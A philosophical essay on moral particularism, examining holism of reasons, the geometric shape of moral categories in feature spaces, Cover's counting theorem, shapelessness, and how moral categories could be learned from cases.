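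A book is either stolen or not, but both features have graded versions. Suppose Ben lent Anna a work in two volumes. The first coordinate could be the probability, on Anna's evidence, that he stole it, and the second could be the share of it she returns to him. In the middle case, she thinks the chance of theft is even and returns one volume. This case cannot belong to both categories, whatever verdict it deserves.

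If the features are graded, at least one of the two categories is split into separate regions. The four cases are the corners of a square, with the right cases at one pair of opposite corners and the wrong cases at the other. Any path inside the square that joins the right cases must cross any path that joins the wrong ones, and the case where they cross cannot be both right and wrong. A flat boundary cannot separate the four cases using only the original two features, but it can if we add whether the book stays available to its rightful owner.

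On Dancy's account, Ben's theft only disables Anna's reason for returning the book to him. The library's claim then gives her a different reason, which counts against returning it to him. The overall effect of a plain fact can therefore reverse even though no single reason has changed sides.

### From holism to particularism

The stolen book category is irregular, like the reduced fare, but it follows a simple rule that a borrowed book should be returned to the lender unless the lender stole it. An irregular shape is therefore not evidence against principles. The disabler example shows that a category can be regular even if holism is true.

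This is an instance of a general objection to the main argument for particularism. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that holism leaves open whether the behaviour of reasons can be codified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they use Kant as an example. Kant arguably thought that the happiness an act would bring counts in its favour when pursuing it is consistent with the categorical imperative, and counts for nothing otherwise. That would make him a holist about happiness, even though few philosophers have believed more firmly in principles.

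Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, gives the most general form of the objection. For any feature, the possible cases divide into those where it is a reason for an act, those where it is a reason against, and those where it is neither. Holism requires only that the feature's role differ between some of these cases. An exceptionless rule, perhaps a simple one, could still sort the cases into these three groups. For example, Väyrynen's survey *Moral Particularism* (2011) considers a principle on which promoting pleasure is always a reason for an act unless the pleasure is sadistic.

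Dancy accepts that holism and principles are logically compatible. But he argues that if holism is true, it would be "a sort of cosmic accident" for principles to capture a whole morality, because nothing about reasons requires them to follow such a pattern. The argument has a geometric version. Most possible boundaries, like most half-spaces, have no exact finite description, so if nothing constrained where the moral boundary ran, it would be astonishing for it to have one.

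Dancy argues that if holism is true, moral facts would fit principles only by accident. But many possible planetary paths are too irregular to describe, and it is still no accident that planets follow paths that people can describe. McKeever and Ridge answer Dancy along these lines. Suppose that being good is being a pleasure without malice. Pleasure would then vary in its moral significance, as holism requires, and the principle describing the variation would hold because of what goodness is. Holism therefore does not settle whether principles would be accidental, which depends on what explains moral facts.

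Väyrynen offers a fuller explanation of why reasons might follow a pattern. If something is a reason in one case but not in another, something should explain the difference, and he calls this the basis of the reason. For instance, luck egalitarians hold that the fact that some people are worse off than others is a reason to reduce inequality, but not when they are worse off through their own choice. The basis here is that reducing the inequality would make things fairer. The exceptions are cases where it would not, so a principle that mentions the basis covers all of them without listing them.

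Dancy agrees that every moral truth has an explanation but denies that the explanation must generalize to other cases. This seems to be the real disagreement, and holism supports neither side. Väyrynen's principles may use moral terms such as "fair", and he denies that generalism requires replacing them with non-moral ones. Such a principle could be true and explanatory without specifying where the region's boundary runs in a space of non-moral facts.

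Schroeder suspects that Dancy was really objecting to one way of explaining reasons, not to generalizations as such. Ross believed that nothing is a prima facie duty unless some acts are prima facie duties in their own right, whatever the circumstances. Holism threatens that view. But someone who thinks that acts are wrong only because God forbids them can deny that anything is wrong in its own right and still accept a completely general rule about wrongness. On this interpretation, Dancy's objection has no consequences for the shape of a category.

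### Whole reasons

Other critics deny that holism is true. Jonathan Bennett, Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz defend the atomist answer to the stolen book case, on which Anna's whole reason includes Ben's ownership of the book.

Cullity sets out Raz's and Crisp's arguments for this. Raz holds that nothing about value is arbitrary, so if an enjoyable act is worth doing in one case and not in another, some difference between the cases must explain why. Raz thinks that whatever is relevant to evaluating an act belongs to the reasons for or against it, so the difference must be part of the reason. Crisp points out that virtue terms usually supply the explanation. On his view, the ultimate reason against a wrongful lie is its dishonesty. In *Ethics without reasons?*, a discussion of Dancy's 2004 book, Crisp repeats that Dancy's examples concern reasons that are not ultimate. He adds that causing suffering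 to a non-rational being seems always to count against an act.

Raz is right that the difference needs an explanation, but that explanation need not be part of the reason. Väyrynen gives the example of plants, which grow because they have water, light and nutrients. They would not grow if frost or pests killed them, but the absence of frost is not part of what makes them grow. Cullity objects that a reason must be able to motivate a rational person who knows the facts, and people who go to the pub because they enjoy it are rarely moved by the thought that their enjoyment isn't sadistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Anthony Price's related worry that if a reason is a large set of facts, the same reason will seldom occur twice, and it becomes doubtful whether people act for reasons at all.

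Crisp's version is harder to dismiss because it appeals to a short list of virtues instead of an ever longer list of conditions. But it doesn't make the region more regular. Whether a lie is dishonest depends on what the speaker and the listener each expect, so a boundary that is flat when dishonesty is a coordinate can still be crooked when the coordinates are plain facts.

### Kagan on adding up

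Holism is about how facts give rise to reasons. A morality could be atomistic and still have reasons that combine in a complicated way, as Kagan (1988) suggests in *The additive fallacy*. He criticizes the contrast argument, a common method in moral philosophy. For example, James Rachels compared two men who each want a young cousin dead so that they can inherit. One drowns the child in the bath. The other comes in meaning to do the same, sees the child slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought the two men behaved equally badly, and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself.

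Kagan objects that this conclusion depends on the assumption that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor. On that assumption, one well-chosen pair of cases is enough to show what a factor contributes everywhere. But if factors interact, the difference between killing and letting die might matter in other cases even though it doesn't matter in this pair.

The rule about harm and consent shows how the method can fail. When consent is 0.6, raising the harm from 0.4 to 0.9 does not change the verdict. A philosopher who compared only those two cases might conclude that harm is morally irrelevant. But when consent is 0.1, the same increase in harm makes a permissible act wrong.

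Wolfgang Schwarz defends additivity as a constraint on how people should describe their values. The happiness of a vicious person seems worse than the happiness of a virtuous one, which suggests that the value of happiness depends on who has it. Schwarz replies that the relevant factor is whether people get what they deserve. If desert is a separate value, the values can still add up.

That may be a good way to organize one's thinking about value, but it makes additivity compatible with almost any pattern of verdicts, because one can revise the list of values until they add up. Desert is an interaction between happiness and virtue, so the complexity has moved from the rule for combining values into their description.

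### Berker's objection

Many particularists reject additivity along with atomism. Berker argues that if they reject both completely, they no longer know what they mean by "a reason". He compares reasons to forces. In Newton's theory, the gravitational pull between two particles depends only on their masses and positions, and the total force on a particle is the sum of the separate pulls. If each pull depended on every other particle too, and nobody could state how it did or how the pulls combined, it would no longer be clear what it means to say that one particle pulls on another.

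Berker considers several definitions of a reason that a particularist might give. If a reason for an act is whatever would make the act right if nothing else were relevant, then it counts in the same direction in every case, and holism is false. Holists also cannot define a reason as something whose removal would make the act less right, because removing one fact may change the force of the others. In Dancy's example, friendship is a reason to help a friend, yet it might be even better to do the same for someone who is not a friend.

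Dancy prefers to say that a reason counts in favour of an act. Berker replies that "counting in favour" makes sense only if the rule of combination respects the direction of each reason. Suppose an act has two reasons with strengths r₁ = −3 and r₂ = 2, where a negative number counts against the act. Berker considers four rules:

| Rule for the total | Result |
|---|---|
| r₁ + r₂ | −1 |
| r₁³ + r₂ | −25 |
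| r₁² + r₂ | 11 |
| r₁ × r₂ | −6 |

The cubed rule is not additive in the strengths, but a reason against the act still lowers the total. With the squared rule, the reason against the act raises the total from 2 to 11, so it is hard to see how it counts against the act. Multiplication has a similar problem, because if r₂ were −2, two reasons against the act would produce a total of 6 in its favour. In a space whose coordinates are the two reasons' strengths, the acts with a positive product would fill two diagonally opposite quarters, like the right cases in the stolen book example.

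Berker calls a rule quasi-additive if reasons in favour always help an act and reasons against always hurt it. If the strengths are numbers rᵢ and the total t changes smoothly with them, this means ∂t/∂rᵢ ≥ 0 for every reason, so strengthening a reason in favour never lowers the total. If acts are right when their total passes a fixed threshold, the path argument above shows that such a rule keeps the right acts connected in the space of reasons.

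Quasi-additivity does not require a finite rule, because a boundary can always slope the same way and still have infinitely many irregular steps. Berker therefore questions how particularists could know that the rule of combination is quasi-additive if, as they say, nobody can write it down. He compares them to someone who says that no formula gives the endless decimal expansion of a certain number, but that a 1 never directly follows a 0 in it.

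Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, replies that particularists could know this much. Perhaps reasons against an act always count against it, but count once in some cases and twice in others, and no finite rule determines which. If the reasons in favour have a strength of 5, the act is right either way when the reasons against have a strength of 2, and wrong either way when they have a strength of 6. At strengths in between, such as 3, the verdict depends on whether the reasons against count once or twice. The irregular part of the boundary would then lie inside a wedge with flat sides, and everything outside the wedge would be easy to classify.

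Lechler admits that Dancy would probably want more variability than this. She also suggests that particularists could infer from the cases they have considered that reasons behave quasi-additively. This reply is weaker, because a particularist who warns against carrying reasons over from old cases to new ones needs to explain why this inference is safe.

A further difficulty is that, according to Dancy, two reasons on the same side can weaken each other. Lechler illustrates this with a choice between two bars. One has live music, but the musicians are bad, which is a reason not to go. The listeners then learn that the band plays folk music, which they don't much like. That is another reason not to go, but they mind bad playing less in folk music, so the bar now seems more attractive than before. Lechler separates the folk music's direct contribution, which is negative, from its indirect contribution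 as an attenuator of the other reason. She thinks it makes sense to call the folk music a reason against going as long as direct contributions keep their direction.

This is a plausible answer to the charge of incoherence. It also means the overall effect of a plain fact can change direction even though every reason behaves as Berker requires. If the musicians were good, learning that they played folk music would make the bar less attractive.

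Berker suggests that particularists might do better to give up the idea that reasons determine verdicts. They could hold that the plain facts of a case, taken together, make an act right or wrong in a way that nobody can codify. In a feature space, cases would then be labelled points, and the boundary between right and wrong would have no finite description. This view is coherent, but Berker points out that particularists would lose their usual argument for it, because that argument starts from how individual reasons behave.

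## Does the shape depend on which features are measured?

In the stolen book example, no straight line can separate the right cases from the wrong ones, but a plane can if we add a third coordinate. Let s be 1 if Ben stole the book, and let r be 1 if Anna returns it to him. The third coordinate is the product s × r, which is 1 only when Anna returns a stolen book to the thief.

| Case | s | r | s × r | r + s − 2(s × r) | Verdict |
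|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben owned it, Anna returns it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| Ben stole it, Anna withholds it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| Ben owned it, Anna withholds it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Wrong |
| Ben stole it, Anna returns it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Wrong |

The weighted sum in the fifth column is 1 for both right cases and 0 for both wrong ones, so a flat boundary where the sum equals ½ separates the right cases from the wrong ones. The earlier proof that one category must be non-convex no longer applies, because the two pairs now have different midpoints, (½, ½, 0) for the right cases and (½, ½, ½) for the wrong ones.

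Suppose the same boundary also settled the graded cases, in which s is the probability of theft and r is the share of the work that Anna returns. The sum is above ½ exactly when one of these numbers is above ½ and the other is below it. In the original square, these right cases fill two opposite quarters with no path between them, even though the same cases all lie on one side of a flat boundary in three dimensions.

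A change of scale can also make a region convex. If an act is wrong when harm × malice is greater than 1, the permissible acts do not form a convex region. On logarithmic scales, where equal steps multiply a quantity by equal amounts, the same rule becomes log(harm) + log(malice) > 0. Among acts with some harm and some malice, the boundary is then flat and the permissible region is convex.

Connectedness is less sensitive to the choice of features. Stretching a scale cannot join two separate pieces. Adding a feature calculated from the existing ones cannot join them either, because any path through the possible cases in the larger space also traces a path in the original one. But adding an independent feature can. If passengers with a serious disability also paid the reduced fare, whatever their age, and severity of disability were a coordinate, a path could run from the young passengers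 to the old ones through disabled passengers of every age in between.

### How many labellings a flat boundary can produce

There are 16 ways to label four cases right or wrong. If the cases are the corners of a square, a straight line can produce 14 of these labellings. The other two are the reversal pattern from the stolen book example and the same pattern with right and wrong exchanged.

The information theorist Thomas Cover published a general formula in 1965. With p cases and n features, a flat boundary can produce

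2 × [C(p − 1, 0) + C(p − 1, 1) + … + C(p − 1, n)]

labellings, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For four cases and two features, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. A third feature adds one more term, and the total becomes 16. The formula assumes that the cases do not line up in special ways. In a plane, for example, no three of them may lie on the same line.

Orhan (2014) proves the formula in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* by adding one case at a time. A line can produce all eight labellings of three corners of the square. For six of these, a line that separates the three corners correctly can also pass through the fourth, so shifting it slightly can put the fourth corner on either side. For the other two, the first three labels determine the fourth. A line can therefore produce 6 × 2 + 2 = 14 labellings of all four corners. For example, suppose someone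 knows that it is wrong to keep Ben's own book from him, wrong to return a stolen book to him and right to withhold a stolen one. Any line that fits these three verdicts will also classify returning Ben's own book as wrong.

With more cases, the result depends heavily on the number of features. Twenty cases can be labelled in 1,048,576 ways, and the formula gives the share that a flat boundary can produce:

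| Number of features | Share of labellings |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 14 | 99% |
| 19 | 100% |

*Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964), a forerunner of the 1965 paper, puts the capacity of a flat boundary at two randomly labelled cases per adjustable weight. A boundary in nine features has ten adjustable weights, counting the threshold, so it reaches the halfway mark at 20 cases.

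Cover also noticed that the theorem applies to many curved boundaries, because adding products of the features as extra coordinates can make a curved boundary flat. Adding enough of these products can make any morality regular. For example, ten yes-or-no features describe 1,024 possible cases. Those features and all their products make 1,023 coordinates, and a flat boundary in that space can produce any labelling of the 1,024 cases, even a random one.

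Using the verdict itself as a coordinate gives the same result even more quickly. If wrong acts score 1 and all others score 0, a flat boundary separates them, whatever the acts are like. Knowing that a moral category is convex in some space therefore reveals almost nothing about morality. Convexity is informative only if the features are chosen without relying on the verdicts and there are far fewer features than cases.

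37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, a post on a pattern recognition website, objects that Cover's reasoning treats all labellings as equally probable, which real categories are not. The objection is fair when the count is used to predict how well a classifier will perform, but random labels are the right comparison for testing whether a successful separation could be a coincidence. Five features chosen in advance would have a 3% chance of separating 20 moral cases with random labels. Separating 20 cases with 19 features would be no evidence of a pattern.

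The separation would also be little help in classifying new cases. Twenty cases can be labelled in about a million ways. With 19 features, for all but two of those labellings, flat boundaries that fit the 20 cases equally well could put a twenty-first on either side.

### McDowell on shapelessness

Many particularists doubt that moral categories have any unity when their members are described in non-moral terms. This idea comes from John McDowell's 1981 paper "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following", and Simon Blackburn named it "shapelessness".

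McDowell was arguing against R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie, who denied that values are genuine features of the world. Roberts (2011) explains in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that McDowell thought this committed them to splitting every value judgment into sensitivity to some value-free feature of the thing judged and an attitude towards that feature. The split is possible only if some value-free classification matches each evaluative one. Supervenience, the claim that moral differences require non-moral ones, might seem to guarantee such a match.

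McDowell replies that it does not guarantee this. However long a list we make of things a moral term applies to, there may be no way to group exactly those things together using only non-moral descriptions. If so, nobody could learn a non-moral word for the same group well enough to apply it to new cases. A person might have to understand the moral term to see why the things belong together.

In a feature space that records every non-moral fact, supervenience means that each point has only one verdict. It allows any arrangement of those verdicts, including a chessboard of right and wrong squares or a random scatter.

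McDowell claims only that there may be no non-moral way to group the things a moral term applies to, and Roberts stresses that McDowell gives no positive argument that there is none. He wants to remove the prejudice that people can apply moral terms rationally only if such a grouping exists. But his claim is stronger than saying that the language lacks a suitable word. Even if someone invented a word for the group, other people might be unable to learn it without already having mastered the moral term.

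McDowell's claim also covers more than thick concepts such as cruelty. Philosophers often cite the passage to show that nobody can divide such a concept into a description and a separate evaluation. Roberts points out that McDowell never distinguishes thick from thin concepts there, so his claim applies equally to a thin concept such as "wrong".

Roberts defines a concept's "shape" as what all the things that fall under it have in common, or their real resemblance. The word does not refer to a geometrical shape in this debate. A convex region in a space of a few non-moral features would be a good candidate for a shape, because its members and everything between them resemble one another in those features. But a category in several pieces can have a shape too. The two right cases with the book are at opposite corners of the square, yet in both Anna leaves the book available to its legal owner,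 which is a real resemblance and arguably a non-moral one.

### Is shapelessness special to morality?

Philosophers usually support shapelessness with examples. Margaret Little observes that a person can be cruel by kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person or forgetting to invite someone to a party, while the pain of a spinal tap is not cruel. She thinks nobody can say what the cruel acts share without using the concept of cruelty. Simon Kirchin imagines a young child who badly wants some chocolate. Not sharing it with her may be cruel, but kind if the aim is to protect her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing it may be kinder. Kirchin suggests that such variations can continue indefinitely, so any non-ethical description of kind acts might fail to cover them all.

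In the chocolate example, the features do interact, because the effect of sharing depends on the other facts. But a short rule can still produce a few reversals, as in the stolen book example. The obvious rule here is to do what is best for the child. Kirchin could object that "best" is an evaluative word, and then the disagreement would be about which vocabulary the rule may use.

Väyrynen states the shapelessness thesis more exactly in *Shapelessness in Context* (2014). The extension of a term is the set of all actual and possible things to which it correctly applies. The thesis is that no real similarity that is non-evaluative and intelligible independently of an evaluative term unites that term's extension. This rules out such a similarity even if it is not part of the term's meaning. For example, a hedonist who thinks that all and only pleasant things are good need not think that "good"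 means "pleasant". If the hedonist is right, goodness has a non-evaluative shape that competent speakers could miss.

The requirement of real similarity also prevents an easy refutation of shapelessness. Multiplying ten yes-or-no features in every combination gives 1,023 coordinates, and any category is a half-space in those coordinates. The products are all non-moral if the features are, but few of them would strike anyone as a way in which two acts are alike. A critic of shapelessness has to find a pattern in features that matter for some reason other than making the category regular.

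Väyrynen mainly objects that the examples show nothing special about evaluation. Philosophers have struggled to define even "horse" or "red" in independent terms. People may also be unable to say what all painful things share without using the concept of pain, yet "painful" is not an evaluative term. Biologists who study the form of organisms classify structures that can keep their role in development when the underlying genes or molecules change, so describing the molecules may not reveal what those structures have in common. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Descriptivism, Normativity and the Metaphysics of Reasons*, give the example of tin openers. Every tin opener is a physical object, but the group of all possible tin openers makes no sense in physics, which has no concept of purpose.

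These comparisons weaken the argument from shapelessness to particularism. Väyrynen argues that the examples show at most that nobody can reduce cruelty to something described without the concept of cruelty. A generalist can accept that and still believe in moral principles. There could even be several hedged principles, each covering a different non-moral kind of act that is wrong if all else is equal, although these kinds have nothing in common.

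Roberts disagrees about the consequences. She argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts are irreducible must accept that they are shapeless, and must therefore be both a holist and a particularist about them. For example, leaving a conversation quietly can be tactful, but so can staying in it and drawing attention to oneself. Interrupting someone is impolite, yet it can be tactful if it saves them from a blunder. She accepts that "animal" may also lack a shape at some lower level of description, but says that what unites animals, being an animal, is still non-evaluative. This distinguishes "animal" from "tactful", but it does not show that the difference matters for principles, because both terms could resist a lower-level definition for the same general reason.

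Väyrynen also doubts that evaluative terms are always shapeless. The standards for many of them vary with context, as the standard for "old" differs between bumblebees and redwood trees. Once a context fixes the standard, a term may have a simple shape. Suppose "selfish" means preferring one's own happiness to a sufficiently greater gain in other people's happiness. If the context sets the required difference at ten units, selfish preferences lie on one side of a point on a line, and anyone can understand that line without the concept of selfishness.

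He extends the idea to terms with several dimensions. If a hiring committee has agreed which qualities make a good philosopher and how much each one counts, its members have a decent chance of classifying new candidates correctly. But the qualities he lists include clarity, rigour and insight, which are themselves evaluative. The example shows that a category can be regular in a space of evaluative features, which a defender of shapelessness can accept.

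### Do moral words apply because of a pattern?

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that moral categories cannot be shapeless. Their paper *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) begins with someone who learns that an act breaks a promise and judges it wrong. The person then learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and judges the act right. After finding out that many more people died as a result, they judge it wrong again. Each fact specifies one more feature of the case.

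According to Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith rest their main argument on what they regard as a platitude, that "predication supervenes on nature". They mean that words apply to things because of how the things are. They argue that if wrong acts had nothing in common at the natural level, it would be incredible that people apply the word "wrong" so consistently to those acts and to no others. They also have an argument about learning, based on people's competence with new cases.

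They argue that people rely on the platitude in everyday moral argument, as when someone asks defenders of abortion why they oppose infanticide, or asks those who reject contraception as unnatural why they accept spectacles. Tsu divides the platitude into two requirements. Unless there is a good reason otherwise, similar things should get the same word, and dissimilar things should get different words. Shapelessness conflicts only with the second requirement. But both everyday examples concern acts that seem similar and get different verdicts, so they support only the first, which a particularist can accept.

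Tsu's own counterexample is jade. Jewellers use the word for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and people apply it consistently even though the minerals differ in structure, chemistry and sometimes colour. Tsu adds that the objection assumes some measure of similarity, and that jadeite and nephrite may count as alike on one measure and unlike on another. Jade would form two separate regions in a space of chemical features, but those regions might lie close together in a space based on how people use and value the stones.

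Jackson, Pettit and Smith can answer that the members of such a category share a disjunctive commonality, meaning a property of the form "F₁ or F₂ or F₃". They developed this idea in response to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that games have no single property in common, only overlapping similarities like those between members of a family. Even if one pair of games shares F₁ and another pair shares F₂, every game has the property of being F₁ or F₂ or F₃.

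If a commonality can include any number of alternatives, every finite set of cases has one, because each case is this one, or that one, and so on to the end of the list. Requiring a commonality then rules out no finite set of cases, just as requiring convexity rules out none when the number of dimensions is unlimited. McNaughton and Rawling report that Jackson does something similar for rightness, describing every possible right act completely and joining the descriptions with "or". The result may be infinitely long, and Jackson grants that people may need ethical language in practice to capture the similarities among the acts.

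Tsu accepts that "F₁ or F₂ or F₃" is more informative than a list of instances, but replies that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have never produced such a formula for games, let alone for wrongness. This is a good reply to the claim that such a formula must exist. But Tsu goes too far in dismissing "jadeite or nephrite" as trivial, along with "stealing or killing". The formula for jade has two parts, but it covers an unlimited number of stones, and a mineralogist can use it to classify new ones. If a comparably short formula covered every wrong act, morality would be codifiable, whether or not the kinds of act it listed resembled each other.

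Tsu also argues that if wrong acts had a natural property in common, people could state it as a principle, so anyone who thinks morality is uncodifiable must also think it is shapeless. Tsu overlooks regular regions that no finite statement describes exactly, which include most half-spaces.

### What a regular region would prove

The choice of features determines how much a regular moral region would count against particularism. The most direct test uses non-moral features, such as how much pain an act causes, whether the person affected agreed to it and how many people died. Suppose wrong acts formed a convex region in a space of a few such features, chosen in advance, and the same boundary correctly classified many new cases. This would be strong evidence against shapelessness, because someone could pick out wrong acts by a non-moral resemblance between them.

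A regular region would not refute every particularist. Holists could still say that some features are disablers, and Holton could still say that no finite set of principles fixes the exact boundary. Tsu notes that Dancy denies that his particularism amounts to shapelessness, and Dancy's later formulation allows for a regular boundary as long as people can judge well without using it. An irregular region would be even weaker evidence for particularism, since the researchers might have left out a feature that would have made it regular.

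It is also hard to keep moral judgment out of the measurements. A scorer who gives a spinal tap a low score for "harm" because it is good for the patient, instead of just describing the pain it causes, may already have decided that it is permissible. "Consent" raises the same problem if scorers don't use the word when they think someone obtained the agreement unfairly.

The coordinates could instead be thick moral features, such as how cruel, dishonest or unfair an act is. If wrong acts formed a half-space and every weight had the same sign, each feature would always count against an act. That would support Crisp against Dancy, who thinks that even thick features can count against one act and in favor of another. But it would not affect McDowell's claim, because cruelty might itself be shapeless in non-moral terms, so that only someone who already understood cruelty could place an act in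 the space. Some of the regularity might also be circular, because people may hesitate to call an act cruel until they have decided that it is wrong.

Features learned from human language fall between these two kinds. A computer model trained on text can learn to represent each described case as a list of numbers, without anyone choosing the features. The training doesn't require labelled verdicts, but the features still depend on people's verdicts, because descriptions of what others do often contain praise and blame. A regular region of wrong acts in such a space would show that people's use of language contains a pattern that matches their verdicts.

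McDowell has no reason to deny this. He thinks people apply moral terms alike because they share interests, feelings and a sense of what is outrageous, and these could shape how they write about everything else. A model might therefore group wrong acts together by picking up the evaluative similarity between them. The result would count against the view that moral verdicts follow no pattern at all, but few particularists hold that view.

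The regularity would trouble McDowell more if it remained after researchers removed the influence of moral language from the features, though it is unclear how anyone could do this completely. The number of features also matters. If a model uses 4,000 numbers for each case, some flat boundary fits any labelling of 4,001 cases, provided the cases do not line up in special ways. Linear probes are flat boundaries fitted to an AI model's internal features, so they need to succeed on cases that were not used to fit them.

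## Can a moral category be learned from cases if nothing descriptive unites it?

Children see a limited number of wrong acts, yet they grow up able to judge acts they have never seen. If wrong acts have nothing in common that can be described in non-moral terms, it is hard to see how children learn to do this. Jackson, Pettit and Smith use this difficulty to argue against particularism.

### The argument from new cases

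As Tsu presents it, the argument has four steps:

1. People are finite and learn from finitely many examples, so nobody learns a term by meeting every case it applies to.
2. People who have learned a term can still apply it to new cases. After enough examples of games, they can say whether an unfamiliar activity is a game, or that it is a borderline case.
3. The best explanation is that the things the term applies to have something in common, and that the learner has picked it up.
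4. Moral terms are no exception, so wrong acts have something in common at the descriptive level.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith allow the common feature to be enormously complex, and to have the form "F₁ or F₂ or F₃". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy gives a similar argument on the generalists' behalf: good judges notice an act's non-moral features and work out from them whether it is wrong. If this ability has an explanation, they must have at least an implicit knowledge of regularities that connect those features to wrongness.

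Particularists think people can judge well without principles, so they need people to be competent with moral terms as much as their opponents do. Tsu mentions experimental work that could suggest people lack this competence and have only a jumble of inconsistent dispositions. But particularists can more easily resist the claim about what explains the competence than deny that people have it.

A weak version of that claim is hard to deny. A person's brain is finite, so at any given time some finite mechanism takes the person from what they notice about a case to a verdict, and their verdicts follow the pattern it produces. But a full description of the mechanism might have to cover billions of neurons, and nobody would call that description a moral principle. The mechanism's verdicts might also sometimes be mistaken. Jackson, Pettit and Smith need the stronger claim that the correct verdicts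 follow a pattern one could find in the acts themselves.

### Could anyone learn a very complex pattern?

The philosopher Jay Garfield objects that a common feature can explain learning only if it is short and clear enough for people to learn. If it were, someone should be able to state it, but nobody has stated such a feature even for games. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can answer that people learn patterns they cannot articulate. Tsu replies that they must then explain how people do this.

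The answer seems right but incomplete. English speakers say "a big red ball" and find "a red big ball" odd, though few of them could state the rule. In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, Pettit later asked how people follow rules they cannot define, such as the rules for judging that something is crimson or is a game. Some rules must be of this kind, because defining every term by other terms would never end.

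Garfield's objection is also a problem for particularists. If a finite learner could not learn a very complex pattern, it could not learn a category with no pattern either. Garfield has shown that competence is hard to explain, but he has not explained it.

A rule's length in English is a poor guide to how hard the rule is to learn. In the stolen book example, a learner who recorded only whether Ben stole the book and whether Anna returned it to him needed an extra coordinate. A learner who already thought in terms of rightful ownership would find the same verdicts easy to learn.

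### Prototypes and the many uses of "and"

In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, Dancy (1999) denies that learning from instances requires similarities that only a generalist can accept. He suggests two other ways people might learn, one drawn from Rosch's work on prototypes and the other from artificial neural networks.

On Rosch's account, people learn to use "bird" by learning the properties of typical birds, even though some birds lack them. Tsu points out that people in Rosch's experiments took longer to identify penguins as birds than to identify robins as birds. If they were checking for a property that all birds share, it would be unclear why penguins took longer.

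The delay is better evidence of how people recognize birds than of what birds have in common. Someone may recognize 7 as odd faster than 3,861, although all odd numbers share an exact property. Comparison with prototypes is itself a pattern, because once the prototypes and the measure of similarity are fixed, they determine whether each new case belongs to the category.

A holist who appeals to prototypes still has to explain how a learner measures similarity. A killing in self-defence resembles a murder in most respects, and the learner has to know that the one respect in which they differ is the one that matters. Prototypes don't supply this knowledge. On this account, the pattern lies in the learner's sense of which acts are alike rather than in a property the acts share.

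Dancy's encyclopedia entry suggests instead that an experienced judge knows "a range of ways in which a feature can contribute" to what one should do. He compares this to knowing the word "and". Competent speakers have no trouble with "two and two make four", "John and Mary lifted the boulder" or "the smoke rose higher and higher", although "and" does not simply join two statements in these sentences. Dancy thinks they know a range of uses with no core meaning and no limited set of paradigm cases. This fits badly with the appeal to prototypes, because prototypes are paradigm cases.

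The comparison with "and" is also weaker than it looks. Its uses are conventional, and a child hears most of them many times. Learning them one by one would not explain how someone understands a use unlike any they have heard, and new cases are what Jackson, Pettit and Smith want explained. Dancy says knowing a feature's range lets a judge see what it does in rather different situations, but this restates the ability without explaining it.

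Dancy does allow for some general knowledge. Smith (2006), in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, notes that in 1993 Dancy accepted that a principle drawn from cases could serve as a "reminder" of the sort of importance a property can have. This is a sensible account of how experience helps, but such reminders would be useless if features did not tend to matter in ways they had mattered before. That tendency is a pattern, though a weak one that allows many exceptions.

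Nate Jackson (not the Frank Jackson who wrote with Pettit and Smith) complains in *John Dewey and the Possibility of Particularist Moral Education* (2016) that Dancy never says how people acquire their sensitivity to reasons. In 1993 Dancy described this sensitivity as a "contentless ability to discern what matters where it matters" and attributed it to a successful moral education. He said little about that education, except that it is probably too late for most of us. Brad Hooker doubts that particularists can give an adequate account of moral education.

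Nate Jackson uses the American philosopher John Dewey's theory of habit to fill the gap. Someone who walks and someone who uses a wheelchair see different places as near or far, and neither consults a rule. Moral habits could work the same way. At Jackson's church, children work with adults to find families in need, choose animals that would help them and raise the money. As they work, other people accept or challenge their descriptions of the situation, and the children gradually come to notice need elsewhere.

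This account plausibly explains how someone could become sensitive to need without first learning a principle about it. But Dewey defines a habit as an acquired disposition to respond in a particular way to certain stimuli. A learner with such a disposition has picked up a regularity, even if nobody puts it into words.

### Rules with exceptions

The philosopher John Horty has developed a logic of defaults, which are rules that hold unless something defeats them. For example, birds fly by default, so someone who hears that Tweety is a bird may conclude that Tweety flies, but should withdraw that conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. In ordinary deductive logic, by contrast, new information never cancels a conclusion that already follows.

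Tsu uses Horty's work to defend particularism. He argues that competence with "bird" consists in knowing defaults, such as that birds fly, and knowing when they fail. He thinks Jackson, Pettit and Smith cannot explain the inference from "Tweety is a bird" to "Tweety flies", because flying is not common to all birds.

This confuses deciding that Tweety is a bird with predicting what Tweety can do, given that he is one. Jackson, Pettit and Smith need a common feature only to explain how people decide whether something is a bird. They can accept that people use defaults to make predictions about birds.

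Defaults bear more directly on the argument when their conclusions are moral verdicts. Two defaults and an order of priority are enough for the stolen book:

- If Anna borrowed the book from Ben, she should return it to him.
- If Ben stole the book, she should not return it to him.
- When these conflict, the one about theft takes priority.

Together they give the correct verdict in all four cases, even though the right cases lie at opposite corners of the square. Anna doesn't need to measure how similar one case is to another, and the halfway cases that were a problem for the geometric account don't arise.

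Dancy would object that Ben's theft disables Anna's reason instead of overriding it. But Schroeder reports that Horty's system can also represent enablers, disablers, intensifiers and attenuators, and that it explains all of them by general principles. Schroeder therefore draws the opposite lesson to Tsu's. He interprets the claim that something is a reason as a summary of the effects of all the defaults that bear on the case. Reasons change from case to case because this summary changes, even though the defaults stay the same.

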